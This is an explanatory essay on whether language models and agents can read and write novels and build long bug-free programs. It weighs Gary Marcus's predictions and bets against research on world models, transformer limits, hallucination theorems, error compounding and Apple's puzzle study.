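# Will generative AI scale to whole novels and long bug-free programs? The sceptical case and the evidence

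## What the sceptics predicted

Generative artificial intelligence is software that produces text, images or computer code on request. The systems that write are mostly language models, which developers improved for years mainly by making them larger and training them on more text. People have long disputed how far that method can go. Sceptics, the best known of whom is the psychologist Gary Marcus, think such systems will keep failing at long tasks such as understanding a whole novel, writing a good one, or building a large program without bugs. Others expect larger and better-trained models to do all three. Unlike most critics of a technology, Marcus has written down his doubts as lists of tasks with deadlines, and has bet money on them.

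### Models, tokens, agents and harnesses

A language model is a neural network that has learned to predict text. The network has layers of simple processing units, joined by connections that each have a numerical strength. In training, an algorithm feeds the network text, checks its guesses about what comes next, and adjusts the strengths to make later guesses a little better. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts wrote for policymakers, describes a further stage in which developers reward the model for good answers. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check those answers. To write, the finished model predicts one piece of text, adds it to the existing text, and predicts again.

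Those pieces are tokens. A token is the unit of text a model reads and writes, either a short word or a fragment of a longer one. The context window is the amount of text, in tokens, that a model can take in at one time, and the model's own output uses up part of it. *Context windows*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, compares the window to working memory and warns that accuracy and recall get worse as it fills. Windows have become very large. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1*, the model of that name, which came out in September 2026, takes in 1 million tokens and writes up to 128,000 at a time. The guide site AI Toolbox puts a million tokens at roughly 555,000 English words on Anthropic's newer models, which is several ordinary novels. At the same rate, 128,000 tokens come to about 71,000 words, a shortish novel. Most of the argument about novels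 is about whether a model makes good use of everything it has taken in.

Scaling means improving models by using more computing power, more data and larger networks. Most earlier gains came from larger networks and bigger initial training runs, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that since January 2025 gains have come increasingly from the later stages of training and from letting models compute for longer before they answer. This last method also uses more computing power, but when the model answers rather than during training. People who disagree about whether "scaling" has stalled may therefore mean different things by the word.

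A bare language model produces text and stops. An agent is a language model running in a loop in which it uses tools, sees the results and decides what to do next. The harness is the ordinary software around the model that runs the loop, supplies the tools and manages memory. For example, if someone asks a coding agent to repair a program, the model might write a command to run the program's tests. The harness executes the command and puts the error message into the context window. The model then proposes a change, and the harness applies it and runs the tests again. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* says the harness also decides when to stop.

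This division makes test results harder to interpret. Anyone who tests an agent tests the model and the harness together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out. United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* goes further, treating ability as a property of the pair: a strong model can do badly on a long task if its harness has poor memory and no way to recover from errors, and a weaker model can do better in a good harness. When an agent succeeds at something sceptics had called impossible, it is not obvious whether the model or the harness was responsible.

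### Five predictions for 2029

At the end of May 2022, Elon Musk wrote that 2029 felt like a pivotal year for artificial general intelligence (AGI), adding, "I'd be surprised if we don't have AGI by then" (quoted in The Next Web's *Why is Elon Musk too chicken to take a measly $500K bet*, 2022). Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University who had founded a machine-learning company and sold it to Uber, replied with an open letter, *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider* (2022).

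Much of the letter explains why Marcus thought seven years was too short. Current techniques did well on common situations, for which there is plenty of data, and badly on rare ones. Intelligence has many parts, and deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, was good at only some of them. Nobody had an adequate method for building and debugging such complex systems. Marcus argued that the field would have to invent other tools and then put them into practical use, and he doubted that it could do both by 2029, though he did not call the problems insoluble.

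He also complained that "AGI" was too vague to bet on. His own definition was an intelligence that is "flexible and general" and at least as resourceful and reliable as a human's. To turn this into something testable, he adapted a text that he and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, had just written at the request of someone working with the forecasting site Metaculus. The outcome was five predictions, running from the task that most people find easiest to those that call for real expertise. In 2029, Marcus wrote, AI will not be able to:

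- watch a film and tell you accurately what is going on, including who the characters are and what drives them;
- read a novel and reliably answer questions about plot, character, conflicts and motivations, going beyond the literal text;
- work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen;
- reliably construct bug-free code of more than 10,000 lines from a description in ordinary language, or by talking with a user who is not an expert;
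- take arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature and convert them into a symbolic form that a computer can verify.

Marcus offered Musk a $100,000 bet, which Musk would win if AI managed at least three of the five tasks and Marcus would win otherwise. *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong* (Wadhwa and Marcus, 2022) recounts that the technology writer Vivek Wadhwa matched the stake and other backers soon raised the pool to $500,000. Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of the Long Now Foundation, offered to host the wager on its website. A week after the letter, Musk had not replied. In June 2024 Marcus clarified that a single system must do at least three of the tasks, since three separate systems would not count as general.

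The predictions begin "In 2029, AI will not be able to" and do not mention language models or deep learning, a detail that has mattered more as time has passed. A system that combined a neural network with traditional rule-based software, as Marcus had recommended for years, could prove a prediction wrong just as a pure language model could.

In 2024 Musk brought his forecast forward, guessing that AI would be smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025. Marcus offered to bet him $1 million that it would not, and Damion Hankejh raised the offer to $10 million. Musk did not accept. With the offer, Marcus published another list, of things he seriously doubted AI would do by the end of 2025. Eleven were things that ordinary people do, many of them physical, such as cleaning an unfamiliar house or looking after children in one. Three were things that only the most skilled people manage,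 and only occasionally: books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, screenplays worthy of an Oscar, and scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel. He acknowledged that he might be wrong about a few items on the list.

### The bet with Miles Brundage

At the end of 2024 Marcus found someone to bet against. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher, had left OpenAI that October after six years, most recently as its senior advisor for AGI readiness. On 30 December he and Marcus set out ten tasks, drawn from the earlier lists, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* They left out tasks that need a physical body, partly so that the outcome would not depend on advances in hardware.

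If AI systems can perform at least eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage picks. Otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus picks. The two later added a note explaining that the unequal stakes reflect Brundage's confidence, not Marcus's. Both agreed that eight successes would be strong evidence that the "general" in artificial general intelligence had arrived.

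| Task | Whose ability it matches | Earlier list |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a new film, know when to laugh, summarise it without spoilers or inventions, answer questions about it | Ordinary adults | 2022 and 2024 |
| Read new novels and answer questions about them | Ordinary adults | 2022 |
| Write brief biographies and obituaries to the standard of the *New York Times*, without obvious hallucinations | Ordinary adults | 2024 |
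| Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours and solve original puzzles in it | Ordinary adults | 2024 |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Experts | 2024 |
| Build bug-free programs of more than 10,000 lines | Experts | 2022 |
| Write Pulitzer-level books | The most proficient humans | 2024 |
| Write Oscar-level screenplays | The most proficient humans | 2024 |
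| Make Nobel-level scientific discoveries | The most proficient humans | 2024 |
| Convert mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can verify | The most proficient humans | 2022 |

A hallucination, in the table and in the wider debate, is a false statement that a model presents as fact.

A panel of judges acceptable to both men will decide the bet, with wide discretion. The judges are to ask whether a task is technically feasible at modest cost, which the bet puts at about $1 million of computing and 10 person-weeks of effort per task. This helps Brundage, because a task can count even if no company has attempted it, for instance for lack of profit. However, he cannot win with ten unrelated systems. Some tailoring is allowed, on the reasoning that people also need to see a few films before they can write a good screenplay, but a system built from scratch for a single task does not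 count.

Three of the tasks concern novels, programs and books. For the novel task, the system must read new mainstream novels, without reading reviews, and reliably answer questions about plot, character, conflicts and motivations, going "beyond the literal text in ways that would be clear to ordinary people". The 2022 version had asked only about "a novel". The added words guard against contamination, which occurs when test questions, answers or source texts are in a model's training data. A model trained on a century of essays about *Great Expectations* can discuss Pip's motives without working them out. Requiring only what would be clear to "ordinary people" keeps the bar fairly low, because the system doesn't have to produce literary criticism.

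The condition on code is almost word for word that of 2022. The program must run to more than 10,000 lines and be free of bugs, and the system must start from a plain-language description or from conversation with a non-expert. "Gluing together code from existing libraries doesn't count." By the standards of commercial software, 10,000 lines is a small program. The harder requirements are "reliably" and "bug-free". Reliability is how often a system succeeds across repeated tries and varied cases, so one good program does not establish it. In a simple example from Anthropic, an agent that succeeds on 75% of attempts will succeed three times in a row only about 42% of the time. Marcus and Brundage did not specify a number of programs, a success rate, or a way to establish that a program has no bugs. Testing can find bugs but can rarely rule them out. A plain-language description also leaves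 gaps, so the user and the programmer may disagree about whether some behaviour is a bug. The judges will have to settle many of these questions themselves.

The system must write "Pulitzer-caliber" books, both fiction and non-fiction, "with little or no human involvement". The 2024 list did not include the limit on human involvement, which excludes the most common way of making a book with AI now, in which a person plans, selects and rewrites.

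Brundage wins if AI does at least eight of the ten tasks. Three of them are prize-level work in literature, film and science, so he cannot win unless AI manages at least one of those. A commenter on the announcement thought this required more than AGI, since very few people can do any of the three, and told Marcus he had probably got a good deal. The objection is fair if AGI means the abilities of a typical adult. The result of the bet will also be a poor guide to the narrower dispute about long tasks, so the tasks are worth judging separately. Marcus would lose if AI failed at bug-free programs and Pulitzer-level books but did the other eight tasks, and he would win if it could read novels, write them and build the programs but failed at films, obituaries and video games.

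### Three claims that people run together

Sceptics and their opponents tend to switch between three claims. The first is that scaling language models will not be enough to produce general intelligence. The second is that systems of the current kind will keep failing these tasks. The third is that general intelligence will not arrive by a given year.

The claim about method, which Marcus has held longest and repeats most, is that scaling alone will not produce general intelligence. It opposes the view that Nando de Freitas, then a researcher at DeepMind, expressed in May 2022: "It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!" Fortune (2025) quoted the line in a commentary arguing that most of the industry had built on that presumption. Marcus had written in 2018 that deep learning should be one tool among many, comparing it to a power screwdriver in a world that also needs hammers. In later essays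 he asks for neurosymbolic systems, which combine neural networks with explicit rules, programs or logic. In *"Scale Is All You Need" is dead*, he adds that builders should study how people reason and understand the physical world. He does not oppose AGI itself, and told an audience in December 2025 that language models were a "dress rehearsal" for it, as Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025) reported. His claim has no deadline, and only building general intelligence by scaling alone would refute it outright.

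The claim about performance is much easier to refute, because the prediction about each task can be tested separately. If an agent does something a prediction ruled out, that prediction is wrong, even if the agent relied on a harness or other software.

The claim about timing depends on what one counts as general intelligence. Marcus's two wagers measure it by the number of tasks an AI completes, three of five in one and eight of ten in the other. He has been wary of other measures. *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, which he wrote with Quattrociocchi and Capraro, argues that people who think AGI is already here mistake high scores on benchmarks, which developers can often game, for real-world flexibility. That is a reason to prefer human judges and open-ended tasks, and the bet with Brundage has both.

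A person can consistently accept any one of the three and reject the others. Someone might think that scaling is enough but will take until 2050, or that a neurosymbolic system will reach general intelligence by 2028.

The task of converting proofs into code shows how one result can bear on the three quite differently. *Formalizing Mathematics at Scale* (Rammal, Patel and colleagues, May 2026) describes a system from Meta that translated material from 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, a programming language for proofs. A small rule-based program in Lean checks every logical step and rejects any proof with a gap. The system is a harness for thousands of agents, most running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. One agent reads the textbook and breaks it into tasks according to which results depend on which. Worker agents write the Lean code, and reviewer agents and Lean itself accept or reject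 it. When a task fails, another agent writes up the lessons for the next attempt. The system produced a library of more than 45,000 definitions, theorems and other entries, in about 500,000 lines of code.

This evidence counts against the claim about performance. In 2022 Marcus listed the conversion of proofs last, among the tasks that demand the most expertise, and four years later agents were converting whole textbooks. They had not yet passed the test in the bet, which requires success on all the proofs in a sample of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics. The textbook library was also incomplete. Lean can verify a proof but not whether the formal statement means the same as the textbook's, so Rammal and colleagues used three language models to judge that part, which is weaker evidence than a mechanical check. But if the same system went on to convert all 20 papers, the prediction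 about proofs would be false.

The result would not weaken Marcus's claim about method. Rammal and colleagues found that leading models typically failed at their first attempt to prove a standard statement in 20 lines of Lean, but eventually succeeded given enough time and tools. A whole textbook was far beyond what a model could do in one unsupervised attempt. The planning agent's answers got worse over dozens of rounds as its context grew, so the researchers passed much of the analysis to fresh agents with narrower jobs. A language model with a rule-based checker and a lot of ordinary software around it is close to what Marcus has been asking for, and he already counts commercial coding agents as a step in that direction. For his prediction about timing, the result would count as one of the ten tasks.

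Believers in scaling can reply that Lean only checks proofs, that the models had to work out how to write them, and that a stronger model might need far less help. A single successful combination of model and harness can't show which of these readings is right. To find out, someone has to change the model and the harness one at a time, keeping the other fixed.

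## Theory: arguments from how language models work

Some sceptics argue from how neural networks learn, or from what their design lets them compute, that certain failures will persist however large the networks become. These arguments do not depend on any particular test. Marcus makes two of them, one about rules and one about records of the world. Computer scientists have added proofs about what a language model can compute and whether it can avoid making false statements.

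### Rules and variables

A rule, in Marcus's sense, works on a variable, a placeholder that can stand for anything of the right type. For example, the rule for the past tense of a regular English verb is to add *-ed* to the stem. Anyone who knows this rule can apply it to a newly invented verb, because it doesn't depend on which verb fills the place. *Relations between Variables* (Marcus, 2003), a chapter of his 2001 book *The Algebraic Mind*, contrasts applying a rule with looking something up in a table, which works only for the entries already there.

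Marcus's simplest example is copying. Suppose you see four pairs of binary numbers, in which 1010 goes with 1010, 0100 with 0100, 1110 with 1110, and 0000 with 0000. Nearly everyone then says that 1111 goes with 1111. When Marcus trained small neural networks on examples like these, they generally answered 1110. They had learned to copy even numbers, but they turned 15 (1111) into 14 (1110).

The mistake comes from the training method. Back-propagation, which developers still use, changes each connection in proportion to the activity of the unit it comes from. All the training numbers ended in 0, so the last input unit was always off and its connections never changed. The output unit for the last digit was only ever trained to produce 0, and nothing the network learned about the other three digits carried over to it. Marcus concedes that 1110 is a perfectly good statistical inference, since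 no training example ended in 1, but it doesn't follow the rule that people see. Marcus (2018), in *Deep Learning*, reports that adding units or layers did not help.

The argument built on such experiments has two premises. The first is that understanding language, or writing software, requires people to apply rules to cases unlike any they have met. Marcus and his colleagues found signs of this ability in seven-month-old infants, who heard two minutes of "sentences" with a pattern such as *ga na ga* and then looked longer when new syllables broke the pattern. The second is that neural networks do well only on cases close to their training examples. Marcus concludes that more data and larger networks will not be enough, and that AI also needs machinery for handling variables. If he is right, a model writing a large program might correctly close every file it opens in functions that resemble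 thousands of others, but fail to do so in a function with an unusual purpose.

Marcus's Nautilus essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022) also cites a 2021 competition in NetHack, a computer game that generates a new dungeon every time, so a player cannot memorise the map. A program made entirely of hand-written rules beat the best deep-learning entry by a score of three to one. However, the losing entries were game-playing networks that, unlike language models, had not been trained on a large part of the internet.

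Marcus showed in his book that some neural networks can represent rules, although people often quote him as having argued that none can. He objected to one common kind of network, in which many units together represent one variable, when it is trained by back-propagation. That objection may not apply to today's language models, because almost all of them use a newer design, the transformer. In a transformer, the calculation at each token can draw directly on any earlier token in the context window, so the model can copy a word from earlier in the text without having learned anything about that word. Splitting words into tokens also helps. One of Marcus's networks learned from sentences such as "a rose is a rose" but could not complete "a blicket is a ...", because *blicket* had its own unit with untrained connections. A language model splits *blicket* into fragments that occur in many other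 words, so it has already been trained on them.

*Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (Drożdż and Heilbron, August 2026) comes close to repeating the blicket test on modern models. It tested whether models could tell where an object had ended up in generated short stories about a character tidying a room and moving objects between containers. The object was a key or a postcard in some versions, and in others a nonsense word, such as "rint" or "pothlard", or something absurd to put in a drawer, such as a cathedral. The models assigned the nonsense-word stories probabilities at least 10<sup>17</sup> times lower than the ordinary ones, yet their accuracy on the unusual stories stayed within three percentage points of their accuracy on the ordinary ones. This is strong evidence that a transformer can treat an object's name as a variable,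 but weaker evidence about unfamiliar kinds of story, since every plot had the same familiar shape.

A model can also learn an approximation of a rule that fails in cases the usual tests leave out. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, looked inside models that were completing texts about the contents of seven numbered boxes. Given the instruction "remove the jar from Box 2", the models mostly ignored the box and attached a kind of "removed" tag to the jar, which made them less likely to mention a jar anywhere. This worked in the standard test because no two boxes ever held the same kind of object. Tang and colleagues then wrote texts in which Box 0 and Box 3 each held a pill and only the one in Box 0 was removed. Asked about Box 3, a model with 13 billion parameters wrongly left out its pill 56% of the time, and a newer one with 70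 billion did so 27% of the time. When an object was removed and later put back, the error rates were 62% and 1%.

So the premise that networks do well only near their training examples is too strong for transformers in general, but the failures it describes do happen. The comparison between the two models also fits what believers in scaling expect. In *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, the blogger Scott Alexander pointed out that later models had quickly fixed most of the flaws on Marcus's lists. Marcus agreed that later models were more likely to get any given example right, but saw no reason to think the underlying problem had gone away. He called that problem "a lack of cognitive models of the world".

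### Records of people, objects and states

A cognitive model, or world model, is a record of what is true. In June 2025 Marcus, in *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models*, called for such records to be "persistent, stable, updatable". His example is a scene from the children's novel *Farmer Boy* with a boy called Almanzo, a wallet, and a Mr Thompson who shouts and slaps his pockets. A reader keeps a record of all three and what has happened to them, and revises it as the story goes on. A programmer working on a large program needs a similar record of which functions exist, what each expects, and which other parts rely on them.

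The record also has to distinguish between individuals. In *How to Build Marcus's Algebraic Mind*, Chuma, Otsuka and Sato (2026) summarise a point from Marcus's 2001 book that a network that represents things only by their properties cannot distinguish meeting one person twice from meeting two similar people. The plot of a detective novel may depend on that difference.

Marcus argues that long tasks need a record of this kind, and that language models will lose track because they have none. He observes that a database stores everything about Mr Thompson in one place, whereas nobody can point to such a place in a language model. He also cites chess. ChatGPT could explain correctly that a queen cannot jump over a knight, and then make that very move in a game. It played openings well because its training data contains so many of them, but by the middle of a game there are billions of possible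 positions. The computer scientist Mathieu Acher got OpenAI's o3, a leading model at the time, to make illegal moves within four and six moves.

The first observation is open to the objection that a record might exist in a form nobody can read at a glance. Researchers look for one with probes, small classifiers trained to predict some fact, such as which piece is on a square, from a network's internal activity. In the best-known success, researchers trained a transformer only on lists of moves from the board game Othello and found the state of the board in its internal activity. According to Drożdż and Heilbron's summary of this work, the internal board supported the model's predictions even for positions that could never arise in play. Marcus accepts the Othello finding as the one solid result he has seen.

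Other studies have found records that were much worse than the model's performance suggested. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. Nearly 100% of the models' next turns were legal, and they usually found the shortest route. But the street map that the researchers reconstructed from the models' directions had streets with impossible orientations and flyovers that do not exist. When the researchers added detours, the models' route-finding broke down.

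A model with such a bad map can still perform almost perfectly because most next steps are easy to get right. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which players take turns dropping discs into a grid with seven columns and 1,000 rows, and the only illegal move is to choose a full column. A program that picks a column at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions. A better test is whether a model gives the same continuations for two sequences of moves that lead to the same position, and eventually gives different ones for two that lead to different positions. By that standard, the Othello models that Vafa and colleagues examined were also far from the true rules.

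Finding a record with a probe does not show that the model uses it. For *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) trained 24 small transformers on chess games. Probes could read board positions from the models, but in most of them those positions had no causal role in choosing the next move.

Researchers have intervened more successfully with stories. In *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms*, Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) found internal features in three small models that were more active when a text had characters, events and a setting. When they switched off the character-related features and asked a model for a story about repairing a bicycle, it produced repair instructions instead. Switching off all the narrative features lowered accuracy at choosing the right ending for a short English story by 6 to 9 percentage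 points more than switching off random features did. There was no comparable loss on science questions. These features help a model write and follow stories, but responding to the presence of characters is different from recording facts about them, such as which one has the wallet.

Tang and colleagues tested directly whether the 13-billion-parameter model kept a running record of what was in all seven boxes. If it did, a probe at the end of the text should be able to locate any object. For objects that the text had mentioned, the probe gave the right location less than 30% of the time, against about 12% by chance. A different probe, which only had to tell whether an object was in the box the question was about, was right nearly 90% of the time, against 50% by chance. The model gathered the relevant facts when it reached the question instead of keeping a record as it went along.

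This result supports Marcus's description of language models but weakens his conclusion. A transformer has the whole text in its context window at every step and can assemble an answer from it on demand, so it is less clear that it needs a lasting record, as a person who has put down a novel does. But it may not assemble answers well over a long text. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the signal that tied a removal to a particular box weakened with every further operation. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) reports that position in the text, which models were thought to use to look up which things belong together, explains their behaviour only when there are two or three groups of things to tell apart. With more groups, models also rely on other cues.

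People don't keep perfect records either. Drożdż and Heilbron gave 48 people 40 seconds to read each of their stories. Accuracy at recalling an object's location fell from 87% for a single object in one place to 65% for three objects with interleaved moves. Models with about 70 billion parameters stayed near 100%, and even one with 410 million matched the human level. But these stories were only a few sentences long, and Drożdż and Heilbron note that much larger models have done worse than people at finding plot holes, which requires connecting many facts across a longer text.

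### What a transformer can compute in one pass

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, and each layer works on all the tokens at once. The model makes one pass through the layers to produce each token. It can do a lot of calculation in a pass, but only a fixed number of steps that each depend on the one before, however long the text is. Some tasks seem to need more of these sequential steps. For example, a text might describe five cups with a different coin under each, then list thousands of swaps (first and third, second and fifth, and so on). The obvious way to find the final order is to carry out the swaps one at a time.

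William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal formalised this intuition by proving that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and realistic limits on arithmetic precision can compute in one pass only what a certain class of shallow circuits can compute. Most computer scientists believe that no circuit in this class can follow five cups through an unlimited number of swaps. If they are right, no such transformer can do so in one pass, however it is trained.

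The word "unlimited" matters here. Vafa and colleagues also cite a proof that transformers with few layers can represent any finite automaton, meaning any system, like the five cups, with a fixed set of states and fixed rules for moving between them. The two results are compatible because the number of layers can grow very slowly with the number of swaps. A network can combine neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on. A thousand swaps take about ten rounds and a million take about twenty, while large models have dozens of layers. Researchers have found this merging in transformers they trained specifically on shuffles, but Tang and colleagues did not find step-by-step updating across the layers of ordinary language models working on the boxes. The method also takes a lot of computation when there are many possible states, as there would be in a novel or a large program.

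Writing out intermediate steps, known as chain of thought, removes much of the difficulty. A model that writes down the order of the cups after every swap can read it back on later passes, so it only has to work out one swap at a time. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer can simulate any finite automaton if the number of written steps can grow in proportion to the length of the input. If the number can grow as any fixed power of the length, a transformer can solve every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that also grows no faster than some fixed power of the length. The proofs show that suitable connection strengths exist, but not that training will find them.

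The limit on a single pass therefore does little to show that a language model must fail at long tasks if it writes out its working. But the working has to fit into the context window, and a mistake in one line may spoil later ones. A coding agent can also track the cups with less work by writing and running a short program.

### Must a language model hallucinate?

In *Hallucination Is Inevitable* (2024), Ziwei Xu, Sanjay Jain and Mohan Kankanhalli proved that every language model gives some false answers. Their proof uses an old technique called diagonalisation. They number all possible language models and all possible questions, then define the correct answer to question 1 as something other than model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 as something other than model 2's answer, and so on. Every model is therefore wrong at least once.

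The proof is valid, but it defines the truth in whatever way makes the models wrong, and it has no bearing on how often a model errs about Paris or the plot of *Emma*. There are genuine questions that no program can answer in every case. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can determine, for every other program, whether it will eventually stop, so no machine can tell, for every possible program, whether it has bugs. The same limit applies to software written by people, and programmers deal with it by writing programs that are simple enough to check.

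A statistical argument applies more directly to everyday errors. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2024), Adam Tauman Kalai and Santosh Vempala considered facts that follow no pattern, such as the birthdays of obscure people. If many of these facts appear exactly once in the training data, many others probably do not appear at all. A calibrated model, one whose probabilities match real frequencies, must assign some probability to these missing facts. But it cannot distinguish a missing true birthday from a plausible false one, and there are far more false ones. Roughly, if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, such a model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

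The conclusion depends on the model always giving a birthday. Kalai and Vempala, with Ofir Nachum and Edwin Zhang, made this point themselves in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). A system that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator and otherwise replies "I don't know" never hallucinates. They attribute hallucination partly to how tests are scored. If a test gives one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", a guess with any chance of being right raises the expected score. If a wrong answer loses three points, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 75%.

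The theory of learning from examples offers a parallel. Balogh and Jelasity cite a 1967 result that no method can always learn, from samples alone, to produce all the valid sentences of a language and no others. More recent work suggests that a model can learn to produce only valid sentences if it is allowed to leave some out. In both cases, avoiding errors reduces coverage, and a model that avoided all errors by declining every question would be useless.

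The statistical argument applies less to long tasks than its title suggests. It concerns facts that a model recalls from training, but the facts of a new novel are in the context window, and a coding agent can look up how a function works. The argument also doesn't explain one of Marcus's favourite examples, in which ChatGPT described the actor Harry Shearer as British. Shearer was born in Los Angeles, and this is not a rare fact, since thousands of web pages give his background. Marcus blames the lack of a stable record, which explains errors about well-known facts better than rarity does.

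### From worst cases to failure rates

Most of these theorems concern every possible input, or inputs of unlimited length. A single counterexample is enough to establish that a model is unreliable in this sense, but someone who wants a 10,000-line program needs to know how often failures occur in ordinary use. Chess experiments by Balogh and Jelasity show that the failure rate can vary widely with the input. They call a model sound if it replies to every legal sequence of moves with a legal move, and none of their 24 models was sound. One model, trained on 10 million random games, made an illegal move in 97% of games against an opponent that tried to provoke one, 67% against random moves, and 17% against the moves that the model itself rated most likely. Nobody could have predicted these rates from a theorem about soundness. A few lines of ordinary software that stored the board and rejected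 illegal moves would have reduced all three to zero without changing the network.

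## Do small errors add up over a long task? The arithmetic and the experiments

A model that nearly always gets the next step right can still fail most long tasks, because its chance of finishing without a mistake is the chance of getting each step right, multiplied over all the steps. Yann LeCun, a deep learning pioneer, has made this central to his case against language models. He argues that every token a model writes has some chance of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones, so a long enough answer will almost certainly be wrong. PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* reports that he proposed a different kind of network instead.

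### The arithmetic

If each step of a task fails independently with probability *e*, a task of *n* steps succeeds with probability (1 − *e*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The bet between Marcus and Brundage asks for bug-free programs of more than 10,000 lines, so we can treat each line as a step. At one error per 1,000 lines, the chance that 10,000 lines contain no errors is about 0.005%, or one in 22,000. At one error per 10,000 lines, it is about 37%. For a 90% chance, the rate must fall to about one error per 95,000 lines.

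But programmers check their work. Suppose tests and reviews catch 99% of errors, and the repairs introduce no new ones. One error per 1,000 lines then becomes one per 100,000, and the chance that a 10,000-line program is flawless rises from 0.005% to about 90%, even though the first draft is no better. If the checks caught only 90% of errors, the chance would be 37%.

The same formula can also support the case for scaling. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) used it to calculate how many steps a model can complete before its chance of success drops to half. A model with 99% accuracy per step can complete about 69 steps, and one with 99.9% accuracy can complete about 690. The gain of 0.9 percentage points lets the model do tasks ten times as long, even though it looks like stalled progress on a short test.

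### Independence and recovery

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, points out that the formula is correct as algebra. It applies to real systems only if their errors are independent and nothing ever repairs them. LeCun acknowledged that independence is a strong assumption in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, according to Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*. Fridman asked in reply whether a model's training might pull it back towards the truth after a mistake.

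Independence matters because clustered errors affect fewer programs than the same number spread evenly. At one error per 1,000 lines, ten programs of 10,000 lines each contain 100 errors in total. If the errors fall independently, almost certainly every program has at least one, but if all 100 are in one program, the other nine have none.

There is reason to expect errors to cluster. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, cite measurements suggesting that only about 5% to 10% of tokens really depend on distant parts of the text. The others get easier to predict as the text goes on. If most of the risk of error lies in a few important tokens, the formula should not use the total length of the text.

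Clustering can also make a longer task much harder than the formula predicts. *The Architecture of Errors* (2026) discusses a published result in which a model got 59% of three-digit multiplications right but only 4% of four-digit ones. Multiplying two four-digit numbers by hand takes 16 single-digit products, compared with nine for two three-digit numbers. If the error rate per product were constant, accuracy would have fallen only to about 39%.

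A falling success rate on long tasks does not by itself show that errors are compounding. In *Benchmarking the Residual*, Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) suggest testing an agent separately on each short stage of a task, multiplying the success rates, and comparing the product with its success rate on the whole task. An agent that succeeds at each of ten stages 95% of the time should complete all ten about 60% of the time. If it completes them only 40% of the time, something about doing the stages in one run has made the later ones harder, though finding out what would take more experiments.

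### Apple's puzzles

The best-known experiment on the subject is *The Illusion of Thinking*, a study from Apple (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which tested models on the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles in a range of sizes. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as a spare, one disk at a time and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks this takes at least 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1 moves. Most of the models were reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. Each model had 25 attempts per puzzle size, most had up to 64,000 tokens per attempt, and a simulator checked every move.

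The reasoning models did better than ordinary ones on medium-sized puzzles, but beyond a certain size all of them failed almost every time. On the Tower of Hanoi this happened at around eight disks, or 255 moves. As the puzzles approached that size, the models began to write less working, although they had plenty of tokens left. When Shojaee and colleagues put the solution procedure in the prompt, so that a model only had to follow it, the results barely changed.

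Some of the suddenness comes from the puzzle itself. Each extra disk doubles the number of moves and so roughly squares the chance of success. A model with a constant error rate per move that solved five disks 90% of the time would solve seven about 65% of the time, nine about 18% of the time, and ten only 3% of the time. Plotted against the number of disks, that looks like a collapse, even though the model is no more likely to get any given move wrong.

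However, a constant error rate does not explain where the errors occurred. If the rate were constant, the first error would tend to come at about the same move regardless of the number of disks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through more than 100 moves with ten disks but failed before move 50 with twelve. It did far worse on River Crossing, a puzzle about ferrying actors and their agents across a river in a small boat, where it made an error after about four moves of an 11-move solution. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that larger versions of that puzzle are rare on the web and so rarely appeared in the models' training data.

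The most widely shared reply was *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which Alex Lawsen had Claude 4 Opus write. Lawsen later explained that it was meant as a joke, and The Decoder notes that it contains many mistakes, but some of its points are worth checking. One is that large puzzles need more output than a model can produce. This is true of the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi, where the solution has 32,767 moves and a limit of 64,000 tokens allows fewer than two tokens per move. Another, which *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) also notes, is that some River Crossing puzzles in the original test had no solution.

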